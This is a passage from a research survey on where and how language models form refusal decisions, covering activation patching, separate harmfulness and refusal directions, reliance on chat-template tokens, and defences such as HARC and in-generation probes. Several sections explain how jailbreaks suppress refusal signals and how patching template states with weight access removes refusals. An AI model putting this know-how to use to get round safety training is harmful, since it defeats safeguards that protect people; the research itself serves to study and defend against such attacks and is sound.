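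A sufficiency test can also miss parts that are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that recognises "Nobel Peace". An attention head carries information about "Nobel" forward, and a neuron becomes active only when both words are present. Restoring just one word doesn't activate the neuron, even though the circuit fails if either is removed. For the same reason, copying one position at a time could miss a trigger that depends on several positions in the request about the lock.

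Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, ran the test in both directions, although for attention heads rather than positions. Their pairs also differed in one word, such as "bomb" and "model". They first found "detection heads", which attend more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement, and "refusal heads", whose output points along the refusal direction while the model writes its answer. Then they swapped only the outputs of the detection heads and measured how much of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution this accounted for:

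| Model | Harmless output copied into the harmful run | Harmful output copied into the harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In every model, adding the harmful signal had more effect than removing it. One would expect this if the signal also reaches the refusal heads by other routes, although a nonlinear response could produce the same imbalance. The percentages measure an internal signal, not how often the models' behaviour changed.

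Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence concerns sufficiency. To test necessity, they could copy the state at the question mark from the cake run into the bomb run. The model might well still refuse, because later tokens can attend directly to "bomb". Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction for both sufficiency and necessity, but at all positions at once, so their result doesn't show that any particular position is necessary.

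Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate what such experiments can show. If changing a hidden state changes whether the model refuses, intervening there works under the conditions tested, but this doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism of refusal or that the result holds for new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse).

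### How the choice of pairs and scores affects the result

In a pair such as "bomb" and "cake", every difference between the two runs starts at one word. The experiment can show how a signal spreads from that word, but not how often refusals depend on a single word. The request about the lock, for instance, has no single word whose replacement would make it clearly harmless. It would also be hard to find anything but a localized effect in such short requests, since only six positions follow "bomb" in Qwen's version of the question.

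The way researchers score a refusal can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues plotted the loss (negative log-probability) on the phrase "I'm sorry". If a copied state raises the probability of "I'm" from 1% to 90%, while the chance that "sorry" comes next stays at 5%, the loss falls from 7.6 to 3.1. That looks like a large step towards refusal, but 95% of the answers that begin with "I'm" continue in some other way, such as "I'm happy to help". The researchers saw such cases, so they separately marked the copies that produced a full refusal.

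The experiments on Llama-2 used a simpler score, the difference between the model's raw scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word of its response. This score cleanly separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones, but most of the refusals quoted in *Refusal mechanisms* begin with "I cannot" rather than "Sorry". Adewuyi used the same score and calls it lossy.

Attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of each copy instead of running them all. Yeo and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that it works well when the output of interest is a single token, but less well for refusals, which span several tokens.

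### Features upstream of refusal

Patching can show that a position carries a signal, but not what the signal is about. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for the concepts that feed into the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2b-it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic.

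The researchers measured the refusal signal $R$ as the component of the final token's state along the refusal direction $\hat r$ at layer 15. They then calculated how $R$ would respond to changes at layer 5. For a feature with direction $d_k$, in a prompt whose final token is at position $T$, the score is

$$R = \hat r \cdot x_T^{(15)}, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i=1}^{T} d_k \cdot \nabla_{x_i^{(5)}} R$$

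A high $s_k$ means that strengthening the feature slightly would increase the refusal signal. To check this prediction, the researchers added high-scoring features to the hidden states of three requests that the model normally answered:

| Request | Feature added | Reason the model gave for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging someone | Sexual content | It would not write sexually explicit material |
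| A laboratory experiment on a new bacterium | Infectious disease | The bacterium might be a dangerous pathogen |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam | It would not explain how to scam people |

The refusals matched the features, whereas adding the refusal direction itself produced more general objections. For the request about hugging, features with strongly negative scores concerned social gestures, greetings and farewells. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal signal than the top ones. These results are good evidence that early features can cause a refusal, but they come from three requests that the researchers wrote by hand to be close to the border between refusal and compliance. They suspect the gradient would be less informative for requests the model already refuses, because the signal may be saturated.

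The method also doesn't locate the features at particular words. Lee and colleagues summed the gradient over all positions and added each feature throughout the prompt, and they note that summing may hide what individual tokens contribute. In their general account of refusal, attention heads spread the signal "diffusely across token positions" in the middle layers. This is compatible with the sharp peak that Hu and colleagues found, because many positions may carry the signal even if copying the internal state from one of them is enough to cause a refusal.

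Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, paired harmful requests that a model refused with jailbreak versions that succeeded. Their method, LOCA, searches for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's hidden states that make the model refuse. Each change copies one feature at a single position from the refused run. LOCA uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible change, makes the most promising one, then recalculates the gradients and repeats.

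In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LOCA restored refusals with about six changes on average, while two earlier methods generally failed even after 20. In Gemma 2, LOCA did worse when the researchers averaged the gradients over positions, which suggests that the position of each change matters. The six or so changes were sufficient but may not be necessary, since quite different sets might work equally well. The researchers counted a refusal as restored when the first token matched that of the original answer, and they report cases in which this shortcut failed.

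For one successful jailbreak, two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. The first, at the template token that introduces the assistant, strengthened a feature associated with harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark in the request, weakened a feature associated with harmless questions about code.

At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly chose tokens in the user's request, with no preference for words over punctuation. At layer 7 it showed no strong preference between the request and the template. By layer 15 it favoured the template tokens after the request, and nearly all of its choices were punctuation, which the researchers define to include every template token. Hu and colleagues also observed a shift towards later positions in deeper layers, even though the jailbreaks used with LOCA differed from the original requests by far more than one word.

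## The end of the prompt: judging harm and deciding to refuse

In the patching experiments, the signal behind a refusal moved towards the last tokens of the prompt in deeper layers. The hidden states there could hold a judgement that the request is harmful, a decision to refuse it, or both. These are easier to tell apart when a model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, because harm and refusal nearly always coincide in a well-trained model.

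### Sorting the model's mistakes

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to compare two positions in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families: the last token of the user's instruction, often a full stop or a question mark, and the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. At both positions, the model can draw on the whole request.

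At each position, the researchers located two reference clusters of hidden states, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. If $\mu_{RH}$ and $\mu_{AH}$ are the centres of these clusters, a simple score shows which one a new state $h$ resembles more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(h, \mu_{AH})$$

A positive score means that the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. The two clusters differ both in harm and in how the model responded, so the score could reflect either. The mistakes show which it is:

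| Request | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the hidden states group by whether the request is harmful, but at the end of the template they group by whether the model refuses it. On this account, if a model wrongly refused the request about the neighbour's lock, the state at the full stop after "cat" would still group with those for harmless requests, while the state at the final token would group with those for refused requests.

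The researchers also tested the other template tokens and a few tokens before them. Only the last token of the instruction sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

States can also form clusters for reasons unrelated to harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained to detect harmful requests had learned trigger words and patterns in how the instructions were phrased, and did poorly on unfamiliar data. Trigger words alone don't explain the table, though. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words. If those words determined the clusters, these requests should have been closer to the harmful cluster at the end of the instruction, but they were closer to the harmless one. Differences in phrasing between the sets of requests are harder to rule out.

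Zhao and colleagues raise another objection in their online summary of the work. The states at the last template token might also group by whether the model judges a request harmful, even when that judgment is wrong. A model that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one would answer it, and the clusters would look the same. Clustering can't show which explanation is right, so the researchers changed the hidden states directly.

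### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the cluster centres at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction comes from the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two is about 0.1, so they are almost at right angles. Yet adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests made the models refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the directions represent different things.

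The "reply inversion" test gets around this by changing what the model has to say. The prompt describes what a user wants to do and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A judgement of harm now calls for a word that sounds like compliance, and a judgement of harmlessness calls for one that sounds like refusal. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

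| What the user wants to make | Reply without steering | Change to the hidden states | Reply with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| A cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The second row is weak evidence, because the reply would also stay the same if the refusal direction had no effect. The last row is much stronger evidence, because adding a direction that makes the model refuse ordinary requests made it reply that a request for a bomb could not cause harm. If that direction carried a judgement of harm, adding it should have made the model more likely to reply "Certainly".

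In an online discussion, a reader objected to how the researchers used the word "refusal". This test's "refusal rate" is the share of "No" replies, but "No" is an answer to the question, and a true refusal would decline to answer it. The reader argued that the refusal direction had therefore failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

The researchers confirmed that the rate counted "No" replies. They called "refusal direction" a functional name because they measure refusal by searching replies for typical refusal phrases. They accepted that the direction may work at a shallow level by promoting words with a negative meaning, and that which words come out would depend on the context. They expected that without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still say something like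 "No".

The objection limits what we can conclude about the state at the last template token, but it does not weaken the evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate. The model predicts its first word from that position, so a direction found there may reflect preparation to begin the reply negatively, and calling it a "decision to refuse" may be too strong.

### How a judgement of harm leads to refusal

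If harm and refusal are separate, one would expect harm to influence refusal. Yeo and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. These affected refusal more strongly than the features specific to some categories, so they called them refusal features. They treated the others as harm features.

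Forcing the harm features to negative values reduced the activity of the refusal features on the closing template tokens by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Harm features therefore help activate refusal features. But about half of the refusal activity remained, so either the search missed some harm features or refusal also has other causes.

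Yeo and colleagues also compared successful jailbreak prompts with plainly harmful versions of the same requests, which the models refused. In the jailbreaks, refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama, while harm features were 49% and 10% less active. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that some jailbreaks greatly reduce the refusal signal but leave the harm signal high. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues report that simple probes can detect features linked to harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model writes anything, even when it goes on to comply. Latent Guard, a detector described later, also looks for signs of harm inside the model.

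### Does refusal depend on the template?

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) go further in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, arguing that safety training has taught models a shortcut, in which they rely too heavily on information gathered at the tokens of the closing template when deciding whether to refuse. They call this template-anchored safety alignment. In Llama 3, the closing template consists of five tokens, from the marker that closes the user's turn to the line break after the word "assistant".

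They studied six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They first compared attention at the final token on harmful and harmless requests of equal length. Many attention heads gave more weight to the template and less to the instruction when the request was harmful. For example, one head in Llama 3 8B attended mainly to "tea" in a harmless request about green tea, but to the template word "assistant" in a harmful request about plagiarism.

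Attention weights show where an attention head reads from but don't show what effect the information has. To test that effect, the researchers patched the value states, which are the vectors a head collects from the positions it attends to. They ran the model on a harmful request and replaced the value states in either the instruction or the template with those from a harmless request. A probe at the final token then estimated whether the model was about to comply. In cross-validation, this probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an average accuracy of 98.7%.

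Replacing the template's value states in a few important attention heads shifted the probe's output far towards compliance. Replacing the instruction's value states had much less effect in most of the models, even across hundreds of heads. Because this experiment copies value states from a harmless run into a harmful one, it tests necessity, unlike Hu and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers then kept harmless value states in the template while the model wrote its whole answer to a harmful request. The models complied with a much larger share of requests, matching or exceeding the rates for three established jailbreak methods. The Llama 3 models had resisted some of those methods but were much more likely to comply after this change. The experiment requires access to the model's weights, so it does not measure what an ordinary user could achieve. It is still good evidence that these models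 depend on the template when they refuse, because the harmful words remained in the prompt and every token of the answer could attend to them.

The researchers add that other models may not share this dependence, for instance because their training data happens to contain examples that counteract it.

### The template may pass on an earlier judgement

A refusal can depend on the template without being decided there. As Leong and colleagues describe their patching test, the final token reads from the stored states of earlier positions, and by then the template's states already reflect the harmful instruction. Replacing the instruction's states at that stage changes what the final token reads directly from the instruction, but it doesn't remove the information about the instruction already in the template's states.

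The test therefore shows that information about harm reaches the final token mostly through the template. It doesn't show whether the model computes the harm judgement at the template tokens or copies it there from an earlier position.

The peak that Hu and colleagues found just after the harmful word fits the second possibility. In "How to make a bomb?", that position is the question mark, which is also the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that states group by whether the instruction is harmful. A signal could form there, reach the template through attention and then determine the first word of the answer. Replacing the template's states would block this signal shortly before the answer, while copying a state from just after the harmful word would introduce it at an early step.

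Researchers could test this by stopping the template tokens from attending to the few positions after the harmful word, while leaving the rest of the model's attention unchanged. If refusals disappeared, the template tokens would be relaying a judgement the model made at those positions. If refusals persisted, the model could make the judgement at the template tokens, using the harmful word itself or other parts of the request.

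*Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* reports that a logistic regression on the hidden state at the first assistant token, near the end of the prompt, predicted refusals with 93.1% accuracy on held-out requests. Changing the states there could also reverse the model's decision, which confirms that they affect the answer. But predicting a refusal at this point is fairly easy because the model has begun its turn, and these results don't show where the information came from either.

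### What happens when the template is missing

Removing the closing template tokens seems a more direct test. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without these tokens, which led them to compare the positions on either side. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives examples in which STAR-1, a reasoning model with safety training, refused malicious prompts in their normal format but complied when the researchers removed the formatting tokens.

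Yeo and colleagues saw the same drop in refusals in Gemma and Llama. After examining it more closely, they attributed it to the input being unlike the models' training data, and not necessarily to a loss of refusal features. A chat model learns to reply after a particular marker. Without the marker, it may treat the request as text to continue, and it may behave differently for reasons that have little to do with safety.

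A useful control would be to remove the same tokens from harmless requests and check whether the answers get worse. If they did, the drop in refusals would be weak evidence of where the model decides to refuse. Another control would replace the closing template with a different but familiar one, so that the model still recognises the start of its turn.

Yeo and colleagues therefore measured the refusal features as well as the answers. The features were most active on the closing template tokens and much less active when those tokens were missing. This fits the idea that the template gathers the signal, although the unfamiliar input could have disturbed the features too. The researchers suggest that harmful words earlier in the prompt start the signal, and that it becomes strong on the template tokens because developers fine-tune models with the template in place.

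If that is right, different training should reduce the dependence on the template. *DeShortcut-Align* describes a method that trains a model to behave equally safely with and without the template formatting, and in its examples the trained model refuses in both cases. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because such training would also make prompts without a template more familiar to the model.

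### Checking for harm while the model writes

A model that relies on the end of the prompt has little protection once its answer has begun. Leong and colleagues looked for a way to detach safety from the template. They found that probes for harmfulness trained at the template in Llama 3 8B could also recognise harmful text at the first 50 positions of a response, with the best results in the middle layers. Their method runs such a probe on each position $i$ as the model writes. If $d$ is the probe's direction at one layer, the rule is

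$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i + \alpha d & \text{if } x_i \cdot d > \lambda \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the reading exceeds the threshold $\lambda$, the method strengthens the signal of harm by an amount set by $\alpha$, which should trigger a refusal. Leong and colleagues tested it against a fixed jailbreak prompt (AIM), adversarial suffixes (AmpleGCG) and requests rewritten by another model (PAIR). These are the attack success rates:

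| Model | Attack | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AmpleGCG | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The reductions are large, but the comparison covers only attacks. A lower threshold would also stop more attacks, but it could interrupt harmless answers. A developer would therefore need to know the rate of over-refusal at the same setting. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the shortcut remains. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept.

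### Training harm and refusal to rise together

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, changed the model itself. They began by measuring how three kinds of jailbreak affect the two directions, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. As before, they took the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from the template. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the later layers. At layer 27, successful attacks showed three patterns:

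| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | High | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | High |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The rewriting attack is hard to reconcile with the researchers' general conclusion that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The model complied even though the signal along that direction was high, so a high signal was not enough to produce a refusal, at least at that layer.

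The researchers then averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the response. Both signals were strong again for the persona and rewriting attacks, and moderate for the code attack. The model therefore detected harm in its own output after it had started answering, even when the prompt had not produced a strong harm signal.

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) trains the model so that both signals are strong on every harmful request. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the state at the last instruction token, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the corresponding value for refusal at the template. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

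$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a margin that both signals should reach. If $m$ were 0.5, a harmful prompt with a harmfulness reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1 would have a loss of 0.4, all of it due to the weak refusal signal. Training would then push that signal up. The same kind of loss applies to the averaged states over the start of the response, for attacks that hide the harm until the model begins to write.

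The full training objective also keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones and trains the model on the text of explicit refusals. Training adjusts a small set of added weights, and the method applies the coupling only in layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions are clearly distinct. Because training gradually changes the hidden states, the researchers recalculate the directions at regular intervals.

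Across four jailbreak attacks, HARC reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An average of 50%, for instance, would fall to about 11%. Chua and colleagues report that models with HARC over-refused less than the originals and were about as helpful overall. They also report that HARC balanced robustness, ability and usability better than six other safety methods did.

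After training, prompts from the persona and rewriting attacks moved into the region of ordinary harmful requests, with both signals active. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the loss rewards high values of each signal on harmful prompts without directly making one signal depend on the other. Part of the improvement may also come from the ordinary training on refusals. The attacks were standard, so the results don't show how well the model would resist an adaptive attack aimed at both signals at once.

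### Reasoning models can decide after the prompt

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and the decision to refuse could form anywhere along it. For a prompt $x$ and a chain of thought $c$, the chance of a refusal is

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{refuse} \mid x, c)$$

A word in the prompt can therefore change both the chain of thought the model is likely to write and the answer it gives after a given chain. Measuring the word's effect at the end of the prompt may miss much of this.

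In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested how much the chain of thought affects refusal in four open models. They collected 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They sampled five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain, then scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the prompt alone determined the outcome, fixing the chain of thought would not change the spread of scores.

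In all four models, the chain of thought made a substantial difference to whether the model refused. On some prompts, the standard deviation was about 0.5 across all the answers but close to zero among answers that shared a chain of thought, so the model nearly always refused after some chains and nearly always complied after others. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the average standard deviation with the chain fixed was only 0.003. However, that model refused most of the prompts, so its outcomes varied less even when the chain wasn't fixed.

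To find when the outcome was settled, the researchers chose 32 prompts for which it depended strongly on the chain of thought. They cut each chain after successive sentences and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of a larger one, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it settled more gradually.

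Small differences in that first sentence could greatly change how often the model refused. On one prompt about identity theft, the small DeepSeek model nearly always complied after an opening in which it was "trying to figure out" how someone might commit the crime (average score 0.98). It always refused after an opening that described someone asking it how to do so (0.00). A second model trained on output from the same larger model gave similar results (1.00 and 0.13). The phrase "trying to figure out" was not enough by itself to make the first model comply reliably, since another opening that used it had an average score of only 0.18.

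In the lock example, one chain of thought might begin with the user looking after a neighbour's cat, and another with the user wanting to enter someone else's house. Both openings describe the prompt accurately. The sentence about the cat could affect the answer mainly by making the first opening more likely, and a researcher who examined only one chain would not see this.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, report that models make more of the decision before they reason. They trained a classifier on the hidden state at the first token, before any visible reasoning, in models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families. It predicted refusal or compliance with a balanced accuracy of about 88%. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer, was between 0.84 and 0.95. The likely outcome rarely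 changed after about the first 20% of the reasoning. About 74% of the passages that looked like deliberation came after the model had settled on refusing or complying.

These findings are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who located the decision using prompts chosen because their outcomes varied. If 76% of a balanced set of requests had a settled outcome, a classifier that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would reach 88% accuracy. The end of the prompt may predict the outcome well for most requests but poorly for borderline ones. The title of *First Token Matters* (2026), a paper on the collapse of safety in reasoning models, also points to the start of the output.

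The end of the reasoning can matter too. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track refusal along the chain of thought in several partly safety-trained models. The probe's score dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed set that closes the reasoning. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to certain attention heads that suppress refusal, and removing some of these heads brought attack success below 10%. Template tokens again play a large part, but the model writes these itself, so a map of the input would not include them.

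Refusal also seems harder to isolate inside reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues erased a refusal direction, all four reasoning models complied with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in models without reasoning. The models also typically lost 5% to 30% of their performance on harmless reasoning tests.

### Diffusion models have no single first word

Diffusion language models start with the prompt followed by masked positions, which they fill in over a series of denoising steps, not necessarily from left to right. Every position can usually attend to every other, so the hidden states over the prompt can change as the model fills in the answer. This is impossible in the left-to-right models described so far.

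*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) proposes a safety method for these models, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment. At each early denoising step, it examines the masked positions near the start of the response. For each position $i$ at step $t$, it adds up the probability of words typical of refusal, $m_{\text{ref}}^i(t)$, and of words typical of compliance, $m_{\text{cmp}}^i(t)$. The position counts as showing a refusal signal if

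$$m_{\text{ref}}^i(t) \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad m_{\text{ref}}^i(t) - m_{\text{cmp}}^i(t) \ge \delta$$

and a refusal word is also among the $K$ most likely tokens. A counter records how many steps in a row the signal lasts and returns to zero if it disappears. If the signal persists, the method fixes the refusal in place before later steps can replace it, up to a limited number of positions.

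The method assumes that a refusal may be likely at one denoising step and lost at a later one, even with the same prompt. A gradient map or patching experiment at one step could therefore give a different result from the same experiment a few steps later. To explain a refusal in a diffusion model, a researcher would have to measure the influence of each input position at several steps, including those where the first words of the response become fixed.

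## Images: tracing a hazard from one region to the safety verdict

A picture can make a request dangerous even when its wording is harmless. For example, the safe answer to "Can I cross now?" changes if the photograph shows a red light. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) traced such hazards through three open models: Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They copied hidden states between runs, as Hu and colleagues did with "bomb" and "cake", but they asked the models for a safety verdict instead of checking whether they refused.

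### Pairs that differ in one word or one region

Their benchmark, SSU-Bench (for "safe, safe, unsafe"), combines images and requests that are each harmless alone but sometimes unsafe together. In each of the 57 text pairs, the image is the same and the requests differ in one word. For example, an image of a cliff edge comes with "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In each of the 60 image pairs, the request is the same and the images differ inside one region, where a traffic light turns red, a helmet has a crack, or a detergent pod lies on a child's saucer.

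The edited region covers a median of 2.65% of the image, slightly more than the lock covers in the photograph of the door. The image generator that made the edits also altered some pixels elsewhere. The researchers therefore pasted only the edited region into the safe image, so the two images are identical outside that region.

Each image pair also has a perception question, such as "Is the traffic light red?", whose correct answer differs between the two images. If a model answers it correctly but labels the unsafe combination safe, misperception did not cause the error.

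Two annotators checked that each part was harmless alone. Even without a request, though, Gemma-3 classified 23 of the 60 unsafe images as unsafe, compared with five for Qwen2.5-VL and four for InternVL3. Excluding the pairs that failed this kind of check moved the main result by at most one layer.

### How the study scores a verdict

The instruction tells the model to act as a safety classifier. It should answer "Yes" if the combination is safe and "No" if it is unsafe, without answering the user's request. The researchers read the verdict from the model's raw scores $\ell$ for the two words at the final token:

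$$z = \ell_{\text{Yes}} - \ell_{\text{No}}, \qquad P_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For instance, if "Yes" scores 2.2 higher than "No", $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.90. A model classifies a pair correctly when $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above 0.5 for the safe input and below 0.5 for the unsafe one.

In the main experiment, the researchers replaced hidden states in the unsafe run with those from the safe run, at chosen positions and one layer at a time. The recovery is the fraction of the difference between the two verdicts that this closes:

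$$R = \frac{\tilde{P}^{u} - P^{u}}{P^{s} - P^{u}}$$

Here $P^s$ and $P^u$ are the values of $P_{\text{safe}}$ for the safe and unsafe inputs, and $\tilde{P}^u$ is the value for the unsafe input after the replacement. Suppose the safe input scores 0.90 and the unsafe one 0.10. If copying a few states raises the unsafe input's score to 0.50, the recovery is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5.

This tests whether the states are necessary for the unsafe verdict. The researchers also tested whether the states are sufficient by copying states in the other direction, and found the same stages at nearly the same layers.

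### Three stages from the region to the final token

In the early layers, the changed word or region carries the verdict. Copying the changed word's state restored the safe verdict almost completely, as the design guarantees in the first layers. The image results are less predictable, because the vision encoder can spread information about the edit to other visual tokens before the language model starts. These are the average recoveries over the layers before the final token takes over:

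| Visual tokens copied | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited region | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Everything outside the region | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| All visual tokens | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Equally many random tokens outside the region | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The edited region contains 4% to 6% of the visual tokens. Copying random tokens instead gives near-zero recovery, which rules out the possibility that copying any few dozen visual tokens disturbs the model enough to change its verdict. It also shows that each token in the region contributes far more to the verdict than a typical token elsewhere.

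The concentration is only partial, however. In InternVL3, the tokens outside the region together recovered more than the region itself. The design also partly explains the low score for random tokens. The images are identical outside the region, so a token there can differ between the runs only if information has spread to it from the edit. The control therefore shows that the evidence stays mostly where the researchers put it, but not how often a hazard in an ordinary photograph occupies such a small area.

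In the middle layers, the information that decides the verdict is in the hidden states of the text after the image. This text is the same in both inputs, so its hidden states can differ only because the model has moved information there from the image. Copying all of these states from one input to the other gave a peak average recovery between 0.59 and 0.94, depending on the model.

The last stage is the final token. The researchers define the handoff layer as the first layer at which copying the final token's state gives an average recovery above 0.5. For image pairs, this was layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, layer 18 of 28 in InternVL3 and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma-3. For text pairs, it was layers 45, 19 and 26 in the same models. Recovery rose abruptly at the handoff layer, averaging 0.01 to 0.03 before it and 0.91 to 0.96 from that layer on.

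When the final token was blocked from attending to any visual token, at least 92% of the difference in $z$ between the safe and unsafe inputs remained. Only 24% to 56% remained when the text after the image was blocked from attending to the visual tokens, in the window of layers where blocking had the largest effect. The verdict therefore reaches the final token mainly through the text after the image. That text includes both the user's request and most of the closing chat template, so the experiment does not settle whether the template tokens form the judgement or pass it on.

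### The route is not specific to safety

The three stages might simply be how these models answer any question about an image, since a safety verdict is one such answer. The researchers checked this by repeating the experiment with the perception question in place of the safety instruction. The answer to "Is the traffic light red?" also passed from the text after the image to the final token, with handoff layers of 44, 20 and 26, all within two layers of the values for safety.

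*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar route by blocking attention in several LLaVA models while they answered ordinary questions about pictures. Information about the whole image reached the question tokens in the lower layers, and information about the relevant objects followed in the middle layers. The combined information then moved to the last position in the higher layers.

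The direction at the final token does distinguish safety from perception. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues calculated the safety direction as the average difference between the final token's states for safe and unsafe inputs. At the handoff layer, this direction was nearly the same for text pairs and image pairs, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 in each model. A direction estimated from either kind of pair also changed the verdicts on the other kind. But the cosine similarity between the safety and perception directions was −0.40, −0.46 and −0.03 in the three models.

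Some of that difference could come from the wording of the answers, because the safe image calls for "Yes" under the safety instruction but "No" under the perception question. To test whether the verdict direction merely encodes "Yes", the researchers inverted the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original direction at the handoff layer still pushed the verdict towards safe, now expressed as "No", in all 65 pairs tested in Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 in Gemma-3. Two to four layers later, the same direction pushed the answer towards "Yes", whether "Yes" meant safe or unsafe. The test excluded InternVL3, which could not follow the inverted instruction well enough.

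These results mean that a developer can't monitor a model well by token position alone. After the handoff layer, the final token's state carries whatever answer the model is about to give, so a monitor has to check for the safety direction within that state.

### Other models and less controlled images

The same stages appeared in two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B. The edited region gave an average recovery of 0.34 in both, compared with 0.08 and 0.02 for random tokens. The handoff came at layers 17 to 19 of 30 in Gemma-4 and layers 28 to 29 of 52 in Muse-Glimmer. The relative depth of the handoff changed little with model size. It came 69% to 72% of the way through the three Qwen2.5-VL models (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and 47% to 54% through two sizes of Gemma-3.

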